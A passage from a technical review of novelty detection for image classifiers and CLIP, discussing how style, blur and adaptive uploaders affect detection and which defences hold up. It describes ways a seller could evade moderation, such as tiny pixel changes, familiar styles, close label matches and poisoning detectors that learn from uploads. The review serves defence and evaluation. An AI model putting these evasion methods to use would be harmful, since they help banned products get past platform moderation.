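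Those flags are useful if the classifier can't recognise the drawing. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, counting misclassified drawings as images the detector should flag. With sketches, AUROC rose to 76.8% for maximum softmax probability, 70.9% for energy and 51.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. Maximum softmax probability gave the best results throughout this test, so it suits a platform that wants to find its classifier's mistakes as well as new products.

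In one of their examples, zooming a photograph was enough to change its scores. A standard classifier identified the original as an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and on every score it ranked as more familiar than at least 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, the classifier's confidence that it was an ostrich was still 98%, but the picture ranked as more familiar than only 83.7% of the unfamiliar images on the energy score. The figure fell to 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, another method that uses the classifier's features, but only to 95.3% for maximum softmax probability. The researchers chose this single picture as an illustration, but the result agrees with the averages in the table.

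A further experiment used untrained classifiers with random weights. These classifiers have learned no categories, so every comparison should give an AUROC of about 50%. The comparison with ImageNet-OOD did, but blurred images scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the response to image quality therefore exists before training.

### Grading the size of each change

Long and colleagues treat being out-of-distribution (OOD) as a matter of degree, so they measured how far each image had shifted from ImageNet in content and in style. They used CLIP for this, but the detectors they tested run on an ordinary classifier.

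Their method multiplies a CLIP vector f by a matrix W and splits the result in half, with content in the first half and style in the second. It learns W from short texts. Suppose the starting text is "a photo of a bicycle". "A sketch of a bicycle" changes the style, and "a photo of a sofa" changes the content. For the content halves, training reduces

dist(start, style changed) − dist(start, content changed) + α

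where dist is a distance based on cosine similarity and α is a fixed margin. This pulls the two bicycle texts together and pushes the sofa text away. A matching rule for the style halves does the reverse. CLIP puts images and texts in one space, so the same matrix can split image vectors.

One study sorted more than 11 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of content shift and eight of style shift, based on their distance from nearby ImageNet images in content or style. For most of the eight detection methods tested, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest to the largest content shift. With maximum softmax probability, AUROC rose 5.59 points per level of content shift and fell 1.95 points per level of style shift, so moderate style changes made new content slightly harder to detect.

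Nearly all the pictures in ImageNet-21K are ordinary photographs, so their styles vary little, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the strong effect of style in the ImageNet-OOD results. Every image in this test also counts as unfamiliar, so the test can't show whether familiar drawings produce false flags. Content and style also tend to change together in the collection. Of the 43,793 images with the largest change in style, 88% are also among those with the largest change in content.

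To vary style more freely, Long and colleagues generated images of ImageNet-21K categories in 51 styles, from realistic photographs to cut paper. Most methods were now better at flagging images in extreme styles. Detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by 2.91 points per level of style and 2.71 per level of content, so style affected it at least as strongly as content. Detection with maximum softmax probability improved by only 0.23 points per level of style. When the content had changed little, the methods were also better at flagging generated images than real photographs. The researchers suspect that image generation itself leaves patterns that the classifier detects. A platform using these methods might therefore flag many harmless AI-generated product pictures.

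### Style shifts with CLIP

Results for CLIP detectors are more mixed. The table shows average detection rates on the usual four collections, with 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged. Each row uses the same unfamiliar images but different familiar ones, and has its own threshold.

| Familiar images | MCM | NegLabel | ANTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 56.1% | 74.6% | 88.8% |
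| Newly collected photographs of the same categories | 44.4% | 70.2% | 87.2% |
| Sketches | 29.9% | 72.6% | 86.5% |
| Cartoons, tattoos and other renditions | 23.3% | 79.4% | 86.1% |
| Photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong | 19.1% | 56.8% | 79.2% |

The MCM and NegLabel figures come from Peng and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues, who supplied the ANTS column, list identical figures for those two detectors, so both papers report the same set of measurements. MCM's detection rate falls by more than half on renditions, while NegLabel's rises. The renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 categories, so the rise may have nothing to do with style. All three detectors do worst on the difficult photographs in the bottom row.

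An invented example shows why negative labels could help. A drawing of a bicycle has a similarity of 0.24 to "bicycle" and an average similarity of 0.18 to all the expected labels. A photograph of a meadow has a best similarity of 0.20 and an average of 0.13. At a temperature of 1, MCM depends almost entirely on the gap between the best similarity and the average. The gap is 0.06 for the drawing and 0.07 for the meadow, so MCM rates the meadow as more familiar.

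We can add the negative label "grassland", which has a similarity of 0.20 to the drawing and 0.27 to the meadow. If we compare it with only the best expected label, at NegLabel's temperature of 0.01, the drawing scores 98.2% and the meadow 0.1%. The drawing fits "bicycle" less well than a photograph would, but it fits "grassland" even less well. A negative label such as "doodle" could undo this benefit, because it might fit a drawing of anything.

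The larger CLIP model gave less encouraging results. In tests by Adaloglou and colleagues, NegLabel with 40,000 negative labels caught 64.7% of the unfamiliar images when the familiar ones were standard photographs, 59.7% when they were sketches, 58.6% when they were renditions, and 45.1% when they had blur, weather effects and similar damage. ClusterMine's rate fell from 74.7% to 50.8% when the familiar images were damaged in the same way. A marketplace receives far more blurred phone pictures than cartoons of bicycles, so poor image quality may be a more serious problem for it than unusual style.

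### Training a detector to ignore style

If a detector reacts too much to style, developers can train it to ignore style. They could use the matrix that Long and colleagues learned and compute a novelty score from only the content half of each vector.

They tested the split by using each half to classify images. On ImageNet photographs, the content half was right 67.5% of the time, the style half 7.3%, and the whole vector 70.1%. On renditions, the content half did slightly better than the whole vector (66.8% against 64.8%), so removing style information can help software recognise a familiar object in an unusual form. The content half did slightly worse on images with blur and other damage (43.1% against 44.4%). Blur removes detail from the picture, and splitting the vector cannot restore it.

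These are classification results, and Long and colleagues used the split only to build their benchmark. The small gain on renditions suggests that a detector based on the content half would wrongly flag somewhat fewer drawings, but not that it would catch more new products. The halves also overlap in practice, because the researchers learned the split from text and CLIP aligns text and images imperfectly.

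Ignoring style would also suppress the useful flags on drawings that the platform's classifier can't recognise. A platform could keep two scores, one for content and one for style, and use the style score only when its classifier performs poorly on that style. It would also need examples of its familiar categories in several styles, to set thresholds and to check that the content score stays steady across them.

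### Harm categories need a separate test

The unfamiliar images in these benchmarks show plants, scenes, textures and ordinary objects. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* gives results by kind of harm, but for moderation classifiers rather than novelty detectors. It compares eight annotators' labels for 1,500 AI-generated images with the output of OpenAI's moderation system, ShieldGemma and Rekognition (Amazon's image-analysis service). In each cell below, the first figure is recall, the share of harmful images that the system flagged, and the figure in brackets is precision, the share of its flags that were correct.

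| Kind of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% (93.4%) | 63.4% (93.7%) | 37.2% (59.3%) |
| Sexually explicit content | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) | 20.1% (10.0%) |
| Self-harm | 14.9% (93.3%) | 64.9% (17.5%) | 58.5% (9.4%) |
| Hate speech | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100%) | 56.0% (22.4%) |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 31.7% (9.9%) |

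All three systems do much better on gore than on stereotypes when false alarms are counted. ShieldGemma caught nearly a third of the stereotype images, but only 9.9% of the images it flagged as stereotypes contained them. About 12% of all images contained stereotypes, so flagging images at random would have been slightly more precise.

These percentages are not comparable with the detection rates for NINCO or iNaturalist. The novelty tests fix the share of false flags at 5%, whereas the moderation test used a probability threshold of 0.5 for every system, so its share of false flags varied. The published figures imply a range from zero, for Rekognition on hate speech, to about 40%, for ShieldGemma on stereotypes.

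The threshold also explains some of the low recall. OpenAI's system flagged only 14.9% of self-harm images, yet its AUROC for self-harm was 95%. It ranked the images well but gave most of the harmful ones a probability below 0.5, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three systems had an AUROC between 46% and 49%, so no threshold would make them useful.

The tests also measure different abilities. A novelty detector should flag anything unfamiliar, even if it is harmless, whereas a moderation classifier should also catch harm that looks familiar. On the marketplace, a novelty detector would have a fair chance of flagging gore, since an injured body looks nothing like furniture or cosmetics. Hateful images, however, may consist of familiar things. For example, the annotators disagreed about a picture of a rally with British flags, because the flags alone do not make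 it hate speech. Such a picture could easily look familiar to a detector on a social network where photographs of crowds are common.

The hate speech and stereotype rows come closest to testing novelty, since OpenAI's system and ShieldGemma lack these categories, but low recall there doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone. A high score for any kind of harm counted as a flag, so a correct flag for gore became a false flag for stereotypes if the picture contained no stereotypes. Annotators also agreed less on hate speech and stereotypes than on the other three kinds of harm, and all eight annotators had the same cultural background. Every image was AI-generated, so the test can't separate the difficulty of the subject from the effect of the style.

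The same work does measure one effect of unfamiliar harmful content on detectors of AI-generated pictures. One detector, SPAI, had been trained on images without explicit content. Its average probability that a picture was AI-generated was 87.6% for harmless pictures but only 79.9% for the most extreme ones. After further training on social media images that included explicit material, its average rose to 97.3% for the extreme pictures and fell to 81.4% for the harmless ones. All the test pictures were AI-generated, so part of the rise could come from a tendency to call any explicit picture artificial. A platform would have to test the retrained detector on real photographs before relying on it.

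## Tests against uploaders who adapt, 2022 to 2026

The plants, scenes and sketches in the usual benchmarks come from people who had no reason to avoid a detector, whereas an adaptive uploader changes the upload to evade it. Researchers have measured how much these changes reduce detection, but mostly for very small changes to pixels and mostly for attackers who know far more about the system than a marketplace seller would.

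### What the uploader wants, knows and can change

The seller of nicotine pouches wants the photograph to get a low novelty score while buyers can still recognize the tin of pouches. For the listing to go online, the classifier must also label the tin as a permitted product, such as cosmetics, because the marketplace removes listings labeled as cigarettes.

A seller could change pixel values by amounts too small to notice, but finding changes that work takes calculation. The seller could instead give the picture a style or setting that the marketplace expects, or choose a picture that closely matches an expected description. These changes are visible but need no technical skill.

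The seller's chances also depend on how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker can inspect the detector and work out how its score responds to any change, while a black-box attacker can only observe decisions, such as whether a listing goes online immediately. Many real cases would fall in between. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), a paper on defending CLIP, assumes that attackers have CLIP, because its weights are public, but not the private defences around it. A seller could likewise download CLIP and read the marketplace's category menu, but wouldn't know the detector's threshold or negative labels.

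Fooling an out-of-distribution detector is a different task from fooling a classifier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that existing detectors could fail after minimal changes to an image that left its content intact. These changes could make unfamiliar images look familiar or familiar images look unfamiliar, so someone could also use them to fill a review queue with familiar images.

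### Pixel changes nobody would notice

In 2022, Fort ran attacks of this kind on much stronger detectors, including one based on CLIP. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10, and he used a white-box attack to alter 128 of the unfamiliar images. The results below are for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, which is one step on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary image files use for each colour.

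| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with "in" and "out" words | 94.68% | below 10% |

CLIP lost the most, even though its "out" words were the exact names of the unexpected categories.

This may be because CLIP's similarities are close together, though Fort did not test this explanation. In the earlier scooter example, "bicycle" had a similarity of 0.24 and "scooter" 0.29, so the score was −0.05 and the image looked unfamiliar. If an alteration raises the "bicycle" similarity by 0.03 and lowers the "scooter" similarity by 0.03, the score becomes +0.01 and the image looks familiar.

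An AUROC below 50% means that genuine familiar images usually get higher novelty scores than altered unfamiliar ones. At 41.33%, the altered image scores higher in only 41.33% of pairs, and for CLIP it does so in fewer than 10%. In one of Fort's examples, a photograph of an airplane had a Mahalanobis distance of about 2,800, which is typical of unfamiliar images. Altering it reduced the distance to about 600, well below the 1,000 or so that is typical of familiar images.

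A platform can't fix this by flagging the uploads that look most familiar, because it would flag many ordinary sofas and still miss unaltered images of new products. The uploader could also stop altering the image once its score was average.

A detector can have an AUROC well above 50% and still miss every altered image, because the uploader only has to get below the threshold. If every altered image scores just under a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the altered images outrank about 95% of the familiar ones. AUROC is then about 95%, yet the system flags none of the altered images. Fort does not report detection rates at a fixed threshold, so readers cannot tell from the 71.84% AUROC for relative Mahalanobis distance how many altered images a platform would catch.

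### Averaging two detectors

Fort also averaged the scores of two detectors, one built on a vision transformer and the other on a transformer-ResNet hybrid. The attacker knew both detectors and attacked their average score. Each cell gives AUROC before and after changes of at most 1/255.

| Detector | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.72% → 56.14% | 96.92% → 69.82% |
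| Hybrid | 96.95% → 54.94% | 97.09% → 68.53% |
| Average of both | 97.91% → 68.67% | 97.69% → 78.64% |

The paper reports the loss for the best combination as 9.05 percentage points, but its own figures give 19.05. Averaging therefore removed about 30% of the loss seen with the transformer alone, not the two-thirds that the printed number implies.

The lead of relative Mahalanobis distance over the plain version after the attack also depends partly on the test. It was 31 points on the near-OOD test but 9 on a far-OOD test, in which the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. On the far-OOD test, the attack reduced AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22% for the relative distance and from 99.40% to 34.47% for the plain one. House numbers were no harder to disguise than CIFAR-10 pictures, although they are easier to detect when unaltered.

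The attack's success depended heavily on image resolution. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the software enlarges them to 384 by 384 before scoring. In the main test, the attacker could alter the enlarged version, which has 144 times as many pixels. When Fort allowed changes only to the small original, the AUROC under attack was 93.11% for the plain distance and 90.13% for the relative distance. The results for enlarged images are probably a better guide to marketplace photographs, because those have far more detail than CIFAR images and the test on small originals used only 32 altered images.

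With 128 images, the other figures could also be off by several percentage points. This hardly matters for a drop of 57 points, but it makes small differences between methods unreliable. Fort chose a simple attack for convenience. A stronger one could lower the AUROC values further, and a score that did well may have done so only because this attack was poorly suited to it. He also reports no test of whether the effect survives when someone saves the altered image as a compressed file, as sellers normally would.

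### Attacks that ignore the detector and attacks that include it

Many robustness tests attack only the classifier and then check whether a detector flags the altered input. Such tests may reveal little, as the detector TriScore shows. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines the energy score with two measures of stability: how easily the classifier's decision would switch to another category, and how much its probabilities change when the software mirrors or crops the image. An attack might leave one of these signals looking normal, but Gursoy and Mansard expected it to be harder to keep all three normal.

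TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors, 62% to 72% depending on the classifier, when the attacker ignored it. Gursoy and Mansard then gave a white-box attacker full access to the detector. The next table shows the share of 2,000 images that the classifier got wrong and the detector failed to flag, when the detector falsely flagged 5% of unaltered images.

| Classifier | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker includes the detector |
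|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Swin-T, which looked safest in the first test, did worst in the second. Among images that the classifiers had initially labelled correctly, 85.1% to 99.4% got past the detector. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who takes it into account, and they limit their claims to attackers who don't.

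These images began as ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of which the detector would have accepted, so the attacker only had to keep the novelty score low. A seller of pouches may start with an image that already has a high score and have to lower it, which could be harder. Fort's starting images are closer to a novel upload. The attacker using ImageNet photographs could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, four times the limit in Fort's results, but had to cause a wrong label and avoid a flag at the same time.

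Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reports an even larger drop from an attack with a very different aim. He heavily distorted familiar CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping a classifier's label correct and its confidence almost 100%. Maximum softmax probability and energy flagged none of the distorted images, because both depend on the classifier's outputs, which still looked normal. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the classifier's features instead, flagged all of them. When the attack also took this distance into account, detection fell to 0%, and the classifier still labeled at least 99% of the images correctly.

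These images also began as familiar photographs, so the test never involved disguising an unfamiliar picture. Distortion gave them high novelty scores only when the attack ignored the distance. People could also no longer tell what the distorted images showed. In a pilot at about the same level of distortion, five volunteers recognised only 9% of the pictures. A seller could not use such a picture to show a product, so the test is evidence that the distance score is weak, but not that a usable upload could evade it.

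Borji also attacked several versions of the Mahalanobis detector together, using features from two stages of the same classifier. Detection fell to 0% for every version. Fort's average of two detectors held up better, perhaps because it used two separate classifiers, but the attacks differed too much to compare the results directly.

### How much secrecy helps

Borji suggests that an attacker needs to know only that a platform uses a distance detector, not how the platform configured it. His evidence is that the altered pictures evaded a second detector, fitted to different images, just as completely as the first. However, both detectors used features from the same classifier, to which the attacker had full access.

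Gursoy and Mansard similarly found that pictures made to evade TriScore got past five other scores, including energy and maximum softmax probability, at least 99% of the time. Again, all the scores came from the classifier under attack. Keeping the scoring method secret seems to offer little protection if the attacker has the classifier.

Keeping the classifier secret may help more. When Borji distorted ImageNet photographs so that one classifier kept the right label, a different classifier kept it for only 10% of them at one level of distortion, and for fewer at higher levels. Such heavy distortions carry over to other models unusually badly, though, and small pixel changes often carry over more easily. A platform that uses an unmodified copy of CLIP can't keep its model secret, but it can hide its labels and threshold.

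In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found that restricted access did not fully protect commercial systems. Altered versions of unsafe images could get past all three moderation services they tested.

### Familiar styles and settings

Since Fort's test, nobody appears to have published an attack on MCM, NegLabel or the methods that followed them. The argument that a familiar style would help an uploader evade these detectors therefore rests on how the detectors respond to style in ordinary images.

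MCM was more sensitive to style than NegLabel in the earlier tests. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced NegLabel, links this to MCM's reliance on how well CLIP classifies the expected content. CLIP classifies sketches of familiar objects less accurately than photographs of them, so MCM's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

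Those tests changed the style of the familiar images and left the unfamiliar ones alone, whereas an uploader would change the unfamiliar ones. The tests of ordinary classifiers are closer to the uploader's case. In those tests, several detectors responded to style as well as content, so part of a new object's high score could come from how someone photographed or drew it. An uploader could remove that part by giving the object a familiar style.

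An uploader would probably gain little by changing the style of a photograph of the tin of pouches, because most sellers already take ordinary photographs. Detectors probably got little help from style in the near-OOD tests, where even ANTS flagged only 39.0%. An uploader would gain more with content that usually has a recognisable format, such as a printed advertisement.

A familiar setting could have a similar effect. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes links between objects and their usual backgrounds, such as zebras and grassland, as a main source of misleading associations in models like CLIP. The size of the effect is less clear. The paper criticises CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark for measuring it, for sorting images by how accurately CLIP classifies them rather than directly by background.

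MCM did well on images of boats and birds that shared a water background, which suggests that a familiar setting is often not enough to hide an unfamiliar object. But boats look nothing like birds, and a tin of pouches among pots of face cream would be harder to detect because the tin also resembles the expected content.

### Close matches to expected labels

Evidence on matching descriptions is also indirect, but the scoring formulas give a stronger reason for concern. Neither MCM nor NegLabel checks whether the image shows what the best-fitting label describes. If one expected label fits better and nothing else changes, both methods score the image as more familiar.

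A small change in similarity can change the familiarity score greatly. In the earlier NegLabel example, the tin had similarities of 0.24 to "cosmetics", 0.27 to "snuffbox" and 0.22 to "coin", which gave it a familiarity score of 4.7%. If another photograph of the tin had a similarity of 0.29 to "cosmetics" and the other values stayed the same, the score would be 88.0%. In practice, the similarities to the negative labels would also change, and a full dictionary contains thousands of other words that might fit. NegLabel should therefore be harder to evade this way than MCM, which has no competing labels for unexpected content.

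*From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failures in which CLIP matched a label to the wrong image. Researchers found them by searching automatically for unusual influences on CLIP's matches and then inspecting those influences. The causes included words with two meanings ("crane" for a bird or a machine), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat"), text inside the image, and misleading visual cues. CLIP handled misleading visual cues better than simple linear classifiers did, but it did significantly worse with ambiguous words and text inside images. Larger versions of CLIP did better overall.

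*Dyslexify* (2025) states that text inside images can cause targeted misclassifications, meaning that an attacker can influence which wrong label the model gives. Words on product packaging could also cause misclassifications without any intent to deceive.

These studies all measured how well CLIP matches images with labels. None set a novelty threshold or counted how many unfamiliar uploads passed, so they don't give a detection rate. They do suggest that broad or ambiguous expected labels are risky, because an honest seller's photograph may match one by chance and a seller who adapts can look for a photograph that does.

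Buyers still have to recognize what is for sale, which limits how much a seller can disguise the picture. A picture that looks exactly like a face cream advertisement won't attract many buyers of nicotine pouches by itself. But the seller can use the title and description to tell buyers what the picture leaves out.

### Detectors that learn from uploads

Changing pixels or choosing a photograph carefully affects one listing at a time. Detectors such as AdaNeg and CoEvo store incoming images and use them to score later ones, so one mistake can affect later uploads. If CoEvo accepts a tin as cosmetics and stores its vector among the familiar images, the next tin will closely match a stored image. CoEvo's stored images carry 80% of the weight in the final score.

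*AUTO* (2023) describes a detector with an even smaller store. The detector starts with one training image per category and replaces that image when an upload with the same predicted label scores as sufficiently familiar. A tin that passed as cosmetics could therefore displace the only stored example of cosmetics. The method also retrains the model as uploads arrive. *AUTO* notes that the detector may at first misjudge some familiar images as unfamiliar, and that these mistakes then confuse the model.

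Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explains how such errors can build up without an attacker. Let ρ be the share of wrongly stored items, for example familiar images in the store of unfamiliar ones. The chance that the next stored item is also wrong is approximately

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here a is the chance of a mistake when the store contains no errors, and b measures how strongly existing errors encourage new ones. If b is below 1, the share of errors settles at

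ρ* = a / (1 − b)

If a, the initial chance of a mistake, is 4.5%, errors settle at 9% of the store when b is 0.5 and at 90% when b is 0.95. If b is 1 or more, errors eventually fill the whole store. Balachandran measured an overall value of about 0.95 for b, so these detectors operate close to that threshold.

He tested simple updating detectors on 96 combinations of data and model, covering images, text and documents. The largest losses occurred when unfamiliar items were rare and arrived in bursts, a plausible pattern for a platform. In that case, more than 90% of the items in the "unfamiliar" store were actually familiar. AUROC was on average 16.3 percentage points lower than for the same detector without updates (the abstract reports this figure as a maximum, the main text as a mean). A repeat with new random seeds gave a drop of 11.4 points.

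An uploader would benefit more directly from the reverse error, in which unfamiliar items are in the store of familiar ones. That error lowered AUROC by only 2.6 points, and by 2.8 in the repeat. The larger effect could still help the uploader indirectly. When familiar images get higher novelty scores, the platform has to raise its threshold to keep false flags at 5%, so more new products go unflagged.

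The 2.6-point loss came from accidental mistakes, and uploads chosen to influence the store could cause a larger one. Balachandran cites 2025 work by Su and colleagues on deliberate poisoning of models that adapt while in use. No published test appears to have measured the effect of such poisoning on AdaNeg, ANTS or CoEvo. An uploader would first need to get some images past the detector, or at least into the wrong store, and the benefit would last only until newer images replaced them or staff cleared the store.

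## Defences against altered uploads, 2020 to 2026

Developers can defend against altered images by training the detector on them, proving a limit on how familiar an altered image can look to the detector, replacing CLIP's image encoder with a more robust one, or adding a separate check for signs of alteration. A defence's measured performance depends heavily on the attack its developers tested, and some of the best results come from tests using attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

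### Training on altered images

Most of these methods build on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018. The classifier trains on its familiar categories and on a large, mixed collection of other images, called outliers. For the outliers, it learns to spread its probability evenly over all categories. This works well on unaltered images but gives almost no protection against altered ones.

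Adversarial training adds a search. For each training image, the software looks for the small alteration that does the most damage, then adjusts the classifier to handle the altered version. ALOE, the method that *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* proposes, does this for familiar images and outliers alike. It minimises

average over familiar images of max_δ [−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ × average over outliers of max_δ [H(x + δ)]

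Here δ is an alteration within the allowed limit, and F_y is the probability of the correct category. H is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, and λ sets the weight of the outliers.

The table shows why both familiar and unfamiliar images need altering. CIFAR-10 was the familiar content, and a white-box attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1/255. The figures are detection rates at a 5% false-flag rate, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images.

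| Training images | Unaltered test images | Altered test images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Familiar images and outliers | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered familiar images only | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| Altered familiar images, unaltered outliers | 89.5% | 11.1% |
| Altered familiar images, altered outliers (ALOE) | 94.5% | 46.0% |

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) explains the third row by noting that a classifier trained only on altered familiar images has no information about outliers, so it becomes robust only within its own categories.

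ALOE performs only slightly worse on unaltered images here, but how well it protects against altered ones depends on the task. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar content, ALOE caught only 8.0% of altered unfamiliar images. It caught 38.0% of unaltered ones, compared with 43.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

The test may be harsher than a marketplace in one respect. The attacker also altered familiar images to make them look unfamiliar, which few ordinary sellers would do. The threshold had to rise as a result, and this let more unfamiliar images through.

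Adding ODIN, which corrects the score when an image arrives, raised ALOE's detection rate on altered images from 46.0% to 58.4%. But the attacker knew the classifier and altered images to raise its confidence, as measured by its ordinary probabilities. The attack did not account for ODIN's high temperature and image adjustment, and an attacker who included them might undo some of the gain.

### ATOM and its re-test

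Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATOM* that most outliers are too easy to teach a classifier much. ATOM gives the classifier an extra category for unfamiliar content and chooses outliers before each round of training. With CIFAR-10, it samples 400,000 outliers and ranks them from most to least familiar. It skips the first 50,000, which probably include some images that do show familiar things, and trains on the next 100,000.

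Chen and colleagues report that ATOM caught 98.3% of unaltered unfamiliar images and 79.5% of altered ones. ACET, an earlier method that altered randomly chosen outliers, caught 25.6% of the altered ones.

The second ATOM figure was much lower under a better attack. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked Chen and colleagues' released ATOM models with changes of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of what the models were supposed to withstand. AUROC against photographs of house numbers fell from 99.6% to 8.6% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar content, and from 93.6% to 0.2% with CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues had reported averages of 88.9% and 88.0% after their own attack.

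The two attacks differed so much because training on altered outliers can make the score flat around each outlier. A white-box attack usually follows the gradient of the score. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and fails even if a damaging alteration exists a little further away. Meinke and colleagues combined several attacks and started them from different points, including a lower-contrast version of the image and copies with slight noise.

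ACET's released CIFAR-10 model kept an AUROC of at least 80.5% on all four collections in the re-test, but its CIFAR-100 model lost almost all of its protection. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM on CIFAR-100 with other outliers, it held up much better, with an AUROC of 50.3% to 80.7%, but its classification accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary classifier. A platform that trained such a detector would have to test its own copy by attacking it, because the same method can produce both strong and weak models.

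### Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense

Outlier collections are large and may not resemble what a platform will receive. SaGD, the method in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025), instead trains only on familiar images, which it alters with an attack called Jitter. The network places images of the same category close together in two curved spaces. A new image's novelty score is its distance from one of its nearest neighbours among the training images.

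Adversarial training can produce a network whose errors increase sharply when its weights change slightly. SaGD therefore searches for weights that still work well after small changes. In each training step, it moves the weights in the direction that increases the error most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

The researchers applied five standard attacks to familiar and unfamiliar images, allowing changes of up to 8/255. In the table, each figure for altered images is the average detection rate over the five attacks. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* introduced the ATD defence.

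| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaGD's network with ordinary training | 78.4% | 21.4% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| ATOM | 76.4% | 37.4% | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| ATD | 72.5% | 54.4% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| SaGD | 77.5% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 50.3% |

On CIFAR-10, SaGD recovers most of the lost detection but loses about one percentage point on unaltered images. The comparison probably puts ATOM at a disadvantage, because its outliers here came from a collection of food photographs instead of the far more varied collection used in its own paper.

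In the last row, SaGD caught slightly more CIFAR-100 images after the attacks than before. An attacker trying to lower the novelty score could have left the image unchanged instead of making it easier to detect, so these attacks were probably not aimed at that score. They are standard attacks on a classifier's label, and Li and colleagues don't state that any of them targeted the distance to the training images. The paper also reports a detection rate of 67.8% under the strongest of several attacks it calls adaptive, but at least two of these adapt their own step size, which is different from adapting to the defence. Given the results for ATOM, and for TriScore when the attacker took it into account, the 71.3% is better read as an upper limit.

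Detection also depends heavily on the attack used in training. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD, a more common attack, the detection rate averaged 21.4% over unaltered and altered images, compared with 72.3% for SaGD.

Another method, *HALO* (2025), trains for robust classification and robust detection together. Its tests include transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the alteration on a different model. A marketplace seller who can download a public model but not the platform's own would be in a similar position.

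### A proven limit on familiarity

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Certified detection calculates an upper bound on the model's confidence in an image, which holds for every alteration within a stated limit. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates this bound with interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and carries the ranges through the network.

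Suppose two pixel values are a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, each can be altered by at most 0.01, and the first step of the network computes 4a − 3b. Without alteration, the result is 0.80. The highest a and the lowest b give the largest possible result, 4 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.39 = 0.87. The lowest a and the highest b give the smallest, 4 × 0.49 − 3 × 0.41 = 0.73. The next step starts from the range 0.73 to 0.87, and the software repeats this process through the network until it has an upper limit on the confidence. The ranges always include every possible result, but they can be wider than necessary because later steps may combine extremes that can't occur together.

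The training method GOOD lowers the guaranteed upper limit on a classifier's confidence for outliers. In one example, a classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 categories is given a picture of a chimpanzee, and the calculation guarantees that no alteration of up to 0.01 can raise the probability of any category above 22.7%. If the probability were spread evenly, each category would get 10%.

The next table gives AUROC. "Guaranteed" means that no attack within the limit can push it lower on the test images.

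| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Training | Unaltered | After attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 (limit 0.03) | Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD on all outliers | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (limit 0.01) | Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD on the easiest 80% of outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| | GOOD on all outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

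The guarantee works very well when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the familiar ones. On the harder pair of image sets, it does much more harm to the detection of unaltered images. The training outliers included pictures of CIFAR-10 categories, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on familiar images. In one version, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore required proof of low confidence only for the easier outliers, which improved detection of unaltered images but weakened the guarantee.

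The same three researchers later separated the proof from the classifier. Their second method, ProoD, adds a small network, the discriminator, that estimates only whether an image is familiar. If p is that estimate and K is the number of categories, the probability of category y is

P(y) = p × P_classifier(y) + (1 − p) / K

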